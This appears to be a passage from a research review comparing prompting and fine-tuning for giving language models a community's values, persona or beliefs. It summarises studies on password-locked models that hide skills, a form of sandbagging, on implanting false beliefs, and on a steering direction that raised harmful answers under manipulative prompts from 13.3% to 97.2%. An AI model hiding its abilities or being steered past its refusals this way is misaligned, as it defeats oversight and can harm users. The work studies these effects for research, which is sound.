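|---|---|---|
| 32 in-context examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to a trigger in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt with the name and an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The full system prompt, two sentences long, matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity for both Voldemort and Stalin. Fine-tuning scored higher on a few measures of changed values, including a general test for misaligned answers.

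In-context examples changed the model's stated identity but had little effect on its behaviour. After 32 examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists, while the prompted and fine-tuned versions gave an explanation. A community therefore can't check a model's values by asking it who it is. But these examples were biographical, so they didn't show the model how Voldemort would respond to such a request. A community's examples would normally show the behaviour it wants, as the college friends' old exchanges do.

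The instruction to stay in character made a large difference. When the prompt only named the community, value drift was 0.18, less than half of what fine-tuning produced. Four versions of the prompt that included such an instruction scored between 0.56 and 0.66. This is another reason not to rely on a prompt that only names a community.

The value drift metric would miss most of what a community cares about, since five of its six components measure refusals or alignment. The model adopted the Marie Curie persona deeply but showed almost no drift, because her values aren't harmful. A model that had perfectly adopted a history forum's respect for evidence would also score close to zero.

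### Why the results differ

A reader of the *Personascope* post suggested that model size might be the reason, since a model with 70 billion parameters may follow system prompts much better than one with 8 billion. Training may also change large models less. In a replication also called *Open Character Training*, the blogger mo trained Llama models of both sizes to be sycophantic. The correlation between trait rankings before and after training was 0.42 for the small model and 0.70 for the large one, so the large model's character changed less. The large model praised the curiosity of a user who believed in a flat Earth, but still said that the Earth is round. This is one person's small experiment with a single character, but it supports the reader's suggestion.

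Both studies applied similar pressure by telling models to stop playing a character. But Maiya and colleagues then judged the style of the models' ordinary answers, while the depth score in *Personascope* depends mostly on what a model says about itself. The *Personascope* prompt had also told the model in advance to answer all later questions in character.

The quality of the training probably matters more. Maiya and colleagues trained on about 14 million tokens per character, and leaving out part of the process made their models less robust. Berczi and colleagues used narrow fine-tuning, so their prompt may have outperformed only a weak form of training.

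Small samples are a less likely explanation. Most *Personascope* scores come from eight answers per question, but every Voldemort setup in the table except the name-only prompt had 32. Rescoring those four setups with a second judge model changed depth by at most 0.01, compared with a gap of 0.27 between the full prompt and ordinary fine-tuning. However, the researchers did not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

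For communities, the most important difference between the characters is how famous they are. Voldemort appears in so many texts that his name alone is enough for a depth of 0.85. In the selection calculation, his starting odds are high and the college friends' are very low. Fame may also help training. A commenter on the post *a list of research directions in character training* expects that a deep character will be easier to create from a persona the base model already knows.

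Fame and the quality of training seem the most likely reasons for the disagreement, but nobody has varied them separately. A useful test would be to give a large model the outlook of a little-known forum, once through a carefully written prompt and once through training as thorough as Maiya and colleagues', and then put both versions under the same pressure.

### Beliefs that survive questioning

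Model size can't be the whole explanation, because prompts also failed under pressure on Llama-3.3-70B, the model on which a *Personascope* prompt reached a depth of 0.96. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave this model 24 false beliefs, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For training, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting the false belief, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

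Beliefs instilled by either method carried over well to related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. When the researchers told the models to rely on common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the belief over four turns, the prompted model often gave up its belief, while the trained model usually kept it. The trained model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false weakened its beliefs only slightly. But training was less reliable for beliefs that contradict basic knowledge, such as the belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

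Both methods produced strong beliefs and only the trained ones lasted, but this doesn't rule out the selection view. Two beliefs can look equally strong in a test even when one is much stronger. Suppose a prompt gives a false belief a probability of 99% and training gives it 99.99%. A researcher could hardly tell them apart with a few dozen questions, but an argument that favours the truth by 100 to 1 would reduce the first to about 50% and the second only to 99%.

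Users may also find it easier to discredit a prompt than to outweigh it, because a prompt is text that they can tell the model to disregard. Training leaves no such text, so it would be especially useful against users who tell a model to forget its instructions.

Values may hold up differently under questioning than false beliefs do. A model can keep playing Voldemort without treating what he says as true, but role-play doesn't let it defend a false oven temperature when a user asks for the real one. A forum's view that swearing is harmless fun doesn't contradict any fact, so questioning may undermine it less. Slocum and colleagues note that they didn't test beliefs about what is right or wrong.

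### Resistance to later steering

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training on good behaviour protects a model from later attempts to make it behave badly. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, using 5% of the data to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution, and gave a comparison model the same amount of ordinary training. They then put various personas in the prompt and scored both models' answers on five tests about physical and mental health.

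| Persona in the prompt | Comparison model | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Persona that invites improper mental-health advice | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful adviser prompt lowered the comparison model's score by 64% and the trained model's by 26%. The careful adviser prompt raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trained model still responded to prompts. It also became somewhat more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests compared with 1.5%.

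The trained values also held up better under further training. After the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the trained model's average score on three broader alignment tests fell by 0.10, compared with 0.36 for another model. That other model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have offered similar protection. The study also did not include a model with the same good traits in its prompt, so it shows that training can make values durable, but not that it does so better than prompting.

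Other results on further training are mixed. Anthropic found that the benefit of training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs lasted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that, in situations unlike those in training, later reinforcement learning outweighed the effect of training on documents about aligned and misaligned AI. A community that adapts a model and then trains it for another purpose should test the model's values again.

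### Fading over a long conversation

Prompted values can fade even when nobody challenges them. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to give seven models the personas of eight fictional characters and generated conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models' answers became more like those they gave without a persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two kinds of answer had fallen by 41%. The conversations fitted easily within the models' length limits, so the models could still read the original prompt. Larger models lost less of the persona, but still lost some.

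The personas faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked about the character. Many communities would mainly want practical help. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor prompted to teach by asking questions, which may gradually start giving answers instead. A model prompted with the college friends' norm could easily drift from it in the same way.

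Few conversations last 100 rounds, but fading can start much earlier. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one suggested cause, which is that the model attends less to the system prompt as the rest of the conversation grows.

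Trained characters drift as well. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and found that some moved well away from their usual assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found such drift mainly in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and hardly any in coding. The difference may come from session length, since the main session in *ContextEcho* had 9,643 steps. None of these studies trained one copy of a model on a persona, prompted another copy with the same persona and followed both through a long conversation, so they can't show whether the trained or the prompted persona would fade faster.

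Fading may be fairly easy to reverse. In *ContextEcho*, inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens helped restore the assistant's usual manner in all 23 models. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that models followed users' constraints less well over 50 turns, but recovered whenever new constraints replaced the old ones. A community could therefore try repeating its most important instructions from time to time.

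### Defaults that resist a community's prompt

A developer's training can make a model resist a whole persona as well as particular values. In *Personascope*, a system prompt reached a persona depth of only 0.35 on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B. Claude rarely refused to answer questions about its identity, but it often answered them as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training is a likely reason. Claude adopted all four personas only shallowly, including Marie Curie, so it was not just resisting villains. But a community seldom needs a model to deny that it is an AI, and Claude might reject a false identity and still apply a forum's rules well.

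Training unrelated to values can have a similar effect. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models respond less to persona prompts after training that rewards answers a program can check. This protects their performance from badly chosen personas, but also makes it harder to give them a character with a prompt.

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous draft, makes the most direct comparison. It uses Maiya and colleagues' 11 constitutions both to prompt and to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models judged which answers fitted each constitution better, and the researchers turned these judgements into ratings. Prompts worked well for humour, sarcasm, poetry and nonchalance, but much less well for the loving and misaligned characters. Prompting with the mathematical constitution lowered the model's rating for that character by 26 points, while training on it raised the rating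 by 223.

The researchers also gave models trained on one character a prompt for another, using three of the constitutions. Training explained 78.5% of the variation in the ratings and the prompt 21.5%. Training's share was 95% for how loving the answers were but only 43% for how misaligned they were. A loving prompt could undo most of the misaligned training, while a misaligned prompt hardly affected the loving model.

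One explanation is that the developer had already trained the model to be kind and helpful, so the loving character matched the model's defaults while the misaligned one conflicted with them. If so, a community whose norms conflict with a model's defaults has the most reason to fine-tune it, but that fine-tuning may also be the easiest to undo. The result comes from one small model, though it fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that trained beliefs are weaker when they contradict basic knowledge.

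### When the community changes its mind

Durable values become a problem when a community's norms change. Suppose a forum has trained a model to be gentle with newcomers and later decides that the model is too lenient. The moderators could add an instruction to be stricter, but if the gentleness is as durable as the loving character, the instruction may not be enough, in which case they would have to retrain the model.

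Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a model can resist harmful prompts and still respond to helpful ones. But their helpful persona prompt called for careful advice, which the training had already rewarded, so they didn't test whether a prompt can reverse a trained norm. They also warn that entrenching a persona could lock in one that people don't want.

How durable the values need to be depends on who will use the model. The college friends have little reason to attack their own model, and they can repeat an instruction if the model stops following it. A public forum has to expect hostile users, so it gains more from training. It could train the model on rules unlikely to change, such as a ban on harassment, and use the prompt for norms its members are still debating.

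## Whether fine-tuning reveals values or teaches them

When fine-tuning beats a prompt, the prompt may have failed to bring out community values that the model learned in pretraining, or the model may have learned those values only from the fine-tuning data. The gains that Zhan and colleagues measured on Reddit, for instance, fit both explanations.

Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities have the same problem, because a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill or may have it but not show it. They have found several ways to distinguish the two cases, but these only partly apply to values.

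### The elicitation gap

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to give such answers, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. A capability that a model possesses but does not exhibit is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

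The elicitation gap is how much better a model could do than it does with a given prompt, using only what it already has. Training can close this gap and also add something new, so

lead of training over a prompt = elicitation gap closed + new learning

Suppose a prompted model agrees with a forum's moderators 60% of the time and a fine-tuned one agrees 78% of the time. If a better prompt, with no added facts about the forum, reaches 70%, then at least 10 of the 18 points did not require new learning. The other eight may or may not have required it, because nobody can try every prompt.

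By this standard, naming a forum in the prompt is reasonable, but including hundreds of its past decisions gives the model the information it is being tested on. If such a prompt worked as well as fine-tuning, prompting would be enough in practice, but the model might still have known nothing about the forum beforehand.

### Locking a skill behind a password

An experiment on hidden capabilities requires a model known to have them. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training strong models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to give good solutions with the password and otherwise to imitate the poor solutions of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. They then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of its skill returned. They used its score with the password as a rough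 estimate of how much skill there was to recover.

On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. A moderator's decision, like a multiple-choice answer, is very short, so needing hundreds of decisions to train a model would not show that the model had been ignorant of the forum's norms.

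Unlocking one skill also unlocked others. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the other areas. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either one largely restored both. Training on one area usually restored the others even when each had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with. Results were more uneven for the multiple-choice subjects. One interpretation in the paper is that answering correctly in general is more salient to the model than answering correctly in, say, biology, so training restores correct answering across subjects.

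Needing few examples and generalizing widely are therefore signs that training is revealing a skill. These signs are less reliable when the examples are poor or the skill was locked from the start of training. Demonstrations by a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models' performance above Llama's own, but often left it far below their maximum. In a test with tiny models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. A developer's post-training resembles a lock added afterwards, so values that it has suppressed may return fairly easily, though a toy task with digits is weak evidence for this.

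Rewarding correct answers, without demonstrating any, also restored much of the skill, as long as the locked model sometimes gave a good answer already. A community that has only members' ratings of a model's replies could likewise have trouble if the model never gives a good reply to reward.

### Why a trained score is not a ceiling

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used a new method to hide models' skills behind passwords, then compared ways of recovering them. According to the paper's online summary, fine-tuning worked best. In-context examples worked fairly well, as did prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, but activation steering did not work. This is awkward for the selection view, because the models had the skills by design and prompts still recovered less of them than training did. A prompt may therefore not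 be enough to bring out a community's values, even if a model has already learned them.

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out everything a model can do. The blog post *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on 256 tweets to label text as positive or negative. The model already had this skill, but the prompt told it only to evaluate the text. Four versions of the training data differed only in the labels, and models trained on each version could also label tweets in French. But when the instructions asked for the opposite of the usual evaluation, only models trained with sensible labels ("positive" and "negative", or 1 and 0) ever gave it. Models trained with "horizontal" and "vertical", or with 0 for positive, did not.

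The post argues that someone else might get much better results from the same examples, so a single score after fine-tuning does not show the most a model can do. Its author has tried to overturn published evaluations this way, so far without success. A model could still generalize poorly from a forum's data if, for example, the forum's moderation log used arbitrary codes.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes other ways training can fall short. Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best strategies, the training tasks may leave out the one on which the model holds back, or there may be too few examples. Experiments with locked models can't rule out all such failures, because they test only skills researchers could already observe. The post still gives a reason to expect quick results in ordinary cases. If only a little information distinguishes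 the situations where a model does well from those where it does badly, training should need few examples to make it do well in both. Quick improvement is therefore good evidence that the model already had the skill, while slow improvement is weaker evidence that it did not.

### Measuring how much a model learns

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the vague idea of "few examples" with a quantity. Excess description length (EDL) measures how much information a model takes from its training data that also helps it with new cases. Before the model trains on each case, one records its surprise at the correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that answer. If the model gave it 50%, the surprise is 1 bit, and if it gave it 87%, the surprise is 0.2 bits. Then

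EDL = Σ (surprise at each case before training on it − the final model's average surprise at new cases)

In an invented example, a model trains on eight of a forum's decisions to remove or keep a comment.

| | Surprise at cases 1 to 8 (bits) | Final model, new cases | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm the model already knows | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9 |
| Norm that is new to the model | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 − 1.6 = 4.0 |
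| Random decisions | 1.0 every time | 1.0 | 8.0 − 8.0 = 0 |

The model starts at the same level on the known norm and the new one, and it also finishes at the same level on both, so a before-and-after test would not distinguish them. But it has to take in more than four times as much information to learn the new norm as the known one. Random decisions score zero on this measure however long the model trains, because memorizing them doesn't help with new cases.

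Another clue is how EDL per case changes as training continues. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall from the start when training elicits something, whereas it may rise first when training teaches something. The two norms fit this pattern. If training had stopped after the first case, and the surprise at the second case is typical of new ones, EDL per case would be 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the known norm and 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 for the new one. After all eight cases, it is 0.9/8 = 0.11 for the known norm and 4.0/8 = 0.5 for the new one.

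*Bits That Count*, the companion study, found such patterns in tasks including arithmetic, science questions and instruction following. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Eliciting an ability may also take only a small change to the weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for abilities.

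None of these experiments measured a community's values. EDL depends on the training method, so researchers using it to compare communities should use the same method for each. A model may also learn a forum's style before its judgement, and quick early progress on style can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, which for a forum would be the decision and not the jargon around it.

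### Examples that the model labels itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no labels from people. They gave a pretrained model unlabelled items, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and searched for the set of labels in which the model could best predict each label from all the others. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that make the labels easier to predict. It also enforces simple logic, such as that two different answers to one problem can't both be right. The researchers then prompted or fine-tuned the model with the resulting labels. Since the labels come from the model, any improvement must come from something it had already learned.

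Models fine-tuned this way correctly judged whether answers were true 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. For checking mathematics, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, they were 68.0% with this method and 65.5% with training on people's labels. So the method worked for at least one question of value, on which people broadly agree.

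Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which the method should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". The instructions asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because whether a poem mentions the sun doesn't affect how the model rates it.

Many of a community's norms are equally arbitrary. A model couldn't learn from pretraining that these particular college friends answer bad news with a question, so somebody has to supply that fact. But the poem rule is so simple that a one-sentence prompt would probably convey it. A model can therefore lack a value and still not need fine-tuning to follow it.

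The example also weakens the main evidence that fine-tuning reveals values, which is that the model learns them from few examples. If the model assigned equal probability to 1,000 simple tastes in poetry, singling out one would take log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10, which ten well-chosen comparisons could supply. Learning a rule from few examples shows that the rule is simple in terms of concepts the model already has, but not that the model already associated the rule with anyone.

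*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) applied the same method to groups' opinions. A base version of Llama-3.1-70B answered survey questions as a given group would, and the chat version then used these answers as in-context examples.

| Test | Examples labelled by the model | Examples with real majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
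| Opinions of US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferred style of reply | 78.7% | 79.2% |

The model's own examples worked as well as real ones, and clearly better than a prompt without examples. This is some of the best evidence for the selection view, because the improvement required no new information about the groups. When the examples contained the same number of errors but the errors were random, the model scored about eight points lower on both opinion tests. Consistent examples with some mistakes may therefore help a model more than a few correct answers that don't fit together.

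The method did badly on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, the researchers replaced four of the model's least certain answers with real ones. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, but reached only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the low initial accuracy to sparse coverage in the training text, which is plausible for Nigeria but not for Britain. Four answers to questions with two or three options contain at most 4 × log₂ 3 = 6.3 bits, far too little to teach a country's opinions. The real answers more likely helped the model choose between descriptions of Nigerian opinion that it could already produce. The test used one fixed random seed and at most 180 questions per country, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

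### Why values are not like skills

Tests of skill have right answers, so there is a maximum score. In the password experiments, good code was better than bad code no matter who was asking, and the researchers knew how well the model could do. Values have no such scale. GPT-4.1 can speak as Voldemort or as Marie Curie, and suitable examples could move a model towards either frankness or tact. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model possesses every outlook that a reasonable prompt brings out, including outlooks that contradict each other, so none of them is the model's hidden outlook in the way that writing good code was its hidden skill.

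The values a model returns to when no prompt steers it elsewhere are its default values, which anyone can observe. One could call them its real values, but that would only be another name for the defaults.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation methods on public statements from PolitiFact that had two unrelated labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. In another test, they mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen. No method was reliably confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, as a good method would be. A search for "the model's values" would probably likewise return whichever outlook was most prominent, with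 more confidence than was justified.

The reasoning about skills does apply to prediction. Which comments r/AskHistorians removes is a factual question, and the maximum score for predicting removals depends on how much its moderators agree. A model can have hidden knowledge of the forum's norms, as it can of programming, and GPT-5.4 seems to have had some hidden knowledge of Egyptian opinion. But expressing a community's values or acting on them depends on the outlook a model adopts as well as on its knowledge. Training might therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal by making a familiar outlook more likely, without teaching it anything about the community.

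For values, researchers should also look for spread between norms of the same community. Programming and mathematics both call for correct answers, so unlocking one restored the other, but different communities have no such common goal. Training on a history forum's respect for sources should not improve a model's sense of a gaming forum's jokes. If a model trained only on r/AskHistorians' decisions about jokes also became stricter about missing sources, it probably already associated the two. Researchers would still have to check its new judgements against the forum's decisions, because the model might have relied on a stereotype of the forum.

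### A learning curve for communities

A better test would measure how a model's fit with a community improves as the model is given more of that community's decisions, because the three views predict different curves. Researchers would first rate communities by how well public text covers them. They would then give a model 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on up to about 4,000 of each community's decisions, both through fine-tuning and, as far as space allows, in the prompt. The Reddit studies tested only the two ends of this range.

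| | Well-known communities | Obscure communities |
|---|---|---|
| Selection view | Prompting and training level off within tens of cases, at about the same height | The same, slightly later |
| Training view | Training keeps improving for thousands of cases, while prompting levels off lower | The same |
| Mixed view | Prompting and training level off early, at about the same height | Training improves slowly for thousands of cases, while prompting levels off lower |

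The selection view predicts only a slight delay for obscure communities because, in the earlier calculation, a far lower starting probability required only about five extra examples. The delay would be longer if later examples have less effect than earlier ones, as Bigelow and colleagues found.

A slow rise could have causes other than ignorance of the norms. If moderators depart from their own norm at random in 10% of cases, each decision carries at most 0.53 bits about the norm instead of 1, so a model needs about twice as many decisions. A community may also have many unrelated norms. If it has 50 that come up equally often, a model needs about 225 cases on average to see each one at least once, so even a model that needed only one reminder per norm would improve gradually.

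To allow for this, researchers could add two comparison curves for each community. One would use norms the model has certainly already learned, such as rules against insults and spam, and the other would use an equal number of invented norms. Both sets of decisions would contain as many random errors as the community's own. If the community's curve rose as quickly as the one for familiar norms, training would mostly be revealing what the model had already learned. A curve closer to the one for invented norms would suggest that training was teaching the model the community's norms.

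Researchers could also make an obscure community more familiar to a model. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication in a different notation beforehand cut the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Researchers could similarly train one copy of a model on a small forum's old discussions, without any record of what moderators removed, and then compare how many decisions that copy and an untouched one need. If the selection and mixed views are right about how models learn a community's outlook, the copy trained on the discussions should need far fewer.

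The discussions would have to come from the forum itself, because more general text may not help much. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that further training a model on text in six languages, including Arabic, Serbian and Thai, improved its accuracy at simulating the values of those languages' speakers by an average of only about 1.6% of its earlier score. The training also made some answers worse.

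## What prompting and training do inside the model

Researchers can test a model's answers and also examine the calculations that produce them. If prompting and training cause the same internal change, they may be two ways of bringing out the same value, as the selection view holds. If the changes differ, each method may do something the other can't.

### Finding a value in a model's activity

A language model processes text in a few dozen layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer uses the list to calculate an adjustment, which is added to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it at any point are called activations. Activations depend on the text, so a prompt changes them without changing the model's weights. Training changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations, so researchers can compare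 the two methods by their effect on activations.

The list can be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. To find the direction that goes with a value, researchers average the points for answers that express the value and subtract the average for answers that don't. The result, called the difference in means, is a value vector. If each list had only two numbers, and honest answers averaged (5, 2) while other answers averaged (2, 1), the value vector would be (3, 1). If activation steering with a multiple of this vector makes the answers more honest, the direction helps to cause honest answers and doesn't just accompany them.

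### The same value with and without a prompt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses by default with those it expresses when prompted. They took 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots, such as how to increase one's salary, and had models answer them with an empty system prompt and with a system prompt that told the model to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values, such as achievement or tradition. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time. For each value, they computed an "intrinsic" vector from the answers given with an empty system prompt and a "prompted" vector from the answers given when the model was told to prioritize that value.

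To find what is unique to one vector, the researchers subtracted the part of it that points along the other:

unique part of v_int = v_int − [(v_int · v_prompt) / (v_prompt · v_prompt)] × v_prompt

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the intrinsic vector is (3, 1) and the prompted vector is (2, 4). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, and the prompted vector's dot product with itself is 20. The formula subtracts 10/20, or half, of the prompted vector, which is (1, 2). This leaves (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the prompted vector. Swapping the two vectors in the formula gives (−1, 3) as the unique part of the prompted vector.

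Overlap between two vectors is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example, the cosine is 10/√(10 × 20) = 0.71, and the subtraction removes 29% of each vector's length. Han and colleagues report that the subtraction removed 32% to 73% of the real prompted vectors' norm. If "norm" means length here, the cosines were between about 0.73 and 0.96. This is a large overlap, because two random vectors with so many dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

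The table shows how much steering with each vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's expression of the intended value, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unique part of the intrinsic vector | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Unique part of the prompted vector | +1.62 | +0.52 |

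Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vector steers better because it contains extra information. The questionnaire results clearly support this, but in Qwen's free-form answers, the unique parts of the two vectors worked about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B's English free-form answers, only the prompted vector's unique part had a noticeable effect.

The part the two vectors share seems to represent the value's meaning. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The shared directions roughly reproduced this circle, but the directions in which the vectors differ did not. The vectors affected what the model did as well as what it wrote about itself. In text adventure games, steering towards power made Qwen seek power 7% to 11% more, and steering towards benevolence made it do so 3% less.

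Han and colleagues also studied neurons, small units within a layer that each add a fixed vector to the residual stream when active. Neurons shared by both value vectors were more common than neurons unique to either one, and amplifying the shared neurons raised Qwen's questionnaire scores the most. But an automated method found an identifiable link to values in only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons, so it is unclear what most of them do.

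### More varied answers and more compliant ones

Steering with the intrinsic vector produced slightly more varied answers than steering with the prompted vector. In Qwen2.5-7B's English answers, 36.2% of word pairs were distinct with the intrinsic vector, compared with 34.2% with the prompted vector. Steering with only the unique part of each vector gave 40.2% and 20.3%. For the value of achievement, intrinsic steering produced words such as "work" and "project", while prompted steering produced "achievement" and "goals". The difference was inconsistent in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

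A prompt that names a value may just make the model repeat the name. To check this, Han and colleagues wrote prompts that described behaviour instead, such as seeking out difficult tasks. On a measure of word-pair variety that adjusts for length, vectors from the original prompts scored 0.322, those from the new prompts 0.400 and the intrinsic vectors 0.422. The paper calls this a slight recovery, but it closes 78% of the gap between the original prompts' vectors and the intrinsic ones. The new vectors themselves still favoured a narrow vocabulary. A community whose prompted model sounds stilted could try replacing the names of its values with descriptions of what members do.

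To isolate what was unique to the prompted vectors, Han and colleagues subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector, and the ten differences pointed in similar directions. The researchers then added the average difference to models' activations while trying to get harmful answers from them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests in one set that got a harmful answer with at least one of nine manipulative system prompts rose from 13.3% to 97.2%.

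Han and colleagues interpret this direction as general compliance with instructions, but other tests support that only weakly. The direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 52% on instructions about gender in translations, but lowered it from 30% to 15% on simple, checkable instructions, such as including a keyword. The smallest model's accuracy on these simple instructions also halved, and only Qwen2.5-7B improved, by 2 points. Han and colleagues suggest that the direction adjusts existing behaviour without adding new skills. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not such large losses. The direction may mostly weaken refusals, a possibility they also mention.

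Some link with compliance follows from how the vectors were built. When the system prompt asks for achievement, an answer that expresses achievement obeys the prompt, and one that doesn't usually fails to. The difference between the two groups of answers therefore includes the difference between obeying and not obeying. This doesn't make the finding wrong, since prompts do work through instructions, which may also help explain why a new instruction can so easily cancel prompted values.

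### What "intrinsic" means here

The intrinsic vectors in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* come from finished chat models that answered without a value prompt. They reflect pretraining and the developer's post-training, as well as the question, since someone who asks about a higher salary already invites talk of achievement. Han and colleagues didn't train any models, although the paper's lay summary describes the work as comparing training a model to answer in a certain way with prompting it to.

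The study therefore compares default values with prompted ones, so it can't show what fine-tuning on a community's material does. A model trained on a forum's decisions might have a value vector that resembles the intrinsic one, the prompted one or neither. To find out, researchers would have to extract a third vector from a trained copy of the same model. Nobody seems to have done this for a community's values, but researchers have done related studies of personality, characters and beliefs.

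### Activity before and after training

*Personality Vector* (2025) comes closest to comparing the two methods directly. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to be high or low in each of the Big Five personality traits, then compared their activations with those of the original model prompted to have the same trait. The cosine similarity was above 0.90 in every layer, which the researchers interpreted as strong agreement between the prompted and trained traits.

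This is weak evidence, because the comparison used the models' whole activations instead of the changes. Suppose the original activations are (10, 0, 0), a prompt changes them to (10, 1, 0) and training changes them to (10, 0, 1). The two results have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, although the changes themselves have a cosine similarity of 0.

Comparing only the changes can also mislead. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how training on each of 24 traits shifted a model's activations. The cosine between shifts was positive for all 276 pairs of traits, even opposite ones, mainly because about half of each shift's length lay along one direction they all shared. The changes in two models can therefore look similar just because both models were fine-tuned. Prompting seems to produce a shared shift too, judging by the similar differences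 in Han and colleagues' study. A fair comparison would first remove the shift common to fine-tuned models and the one common to prompted models.

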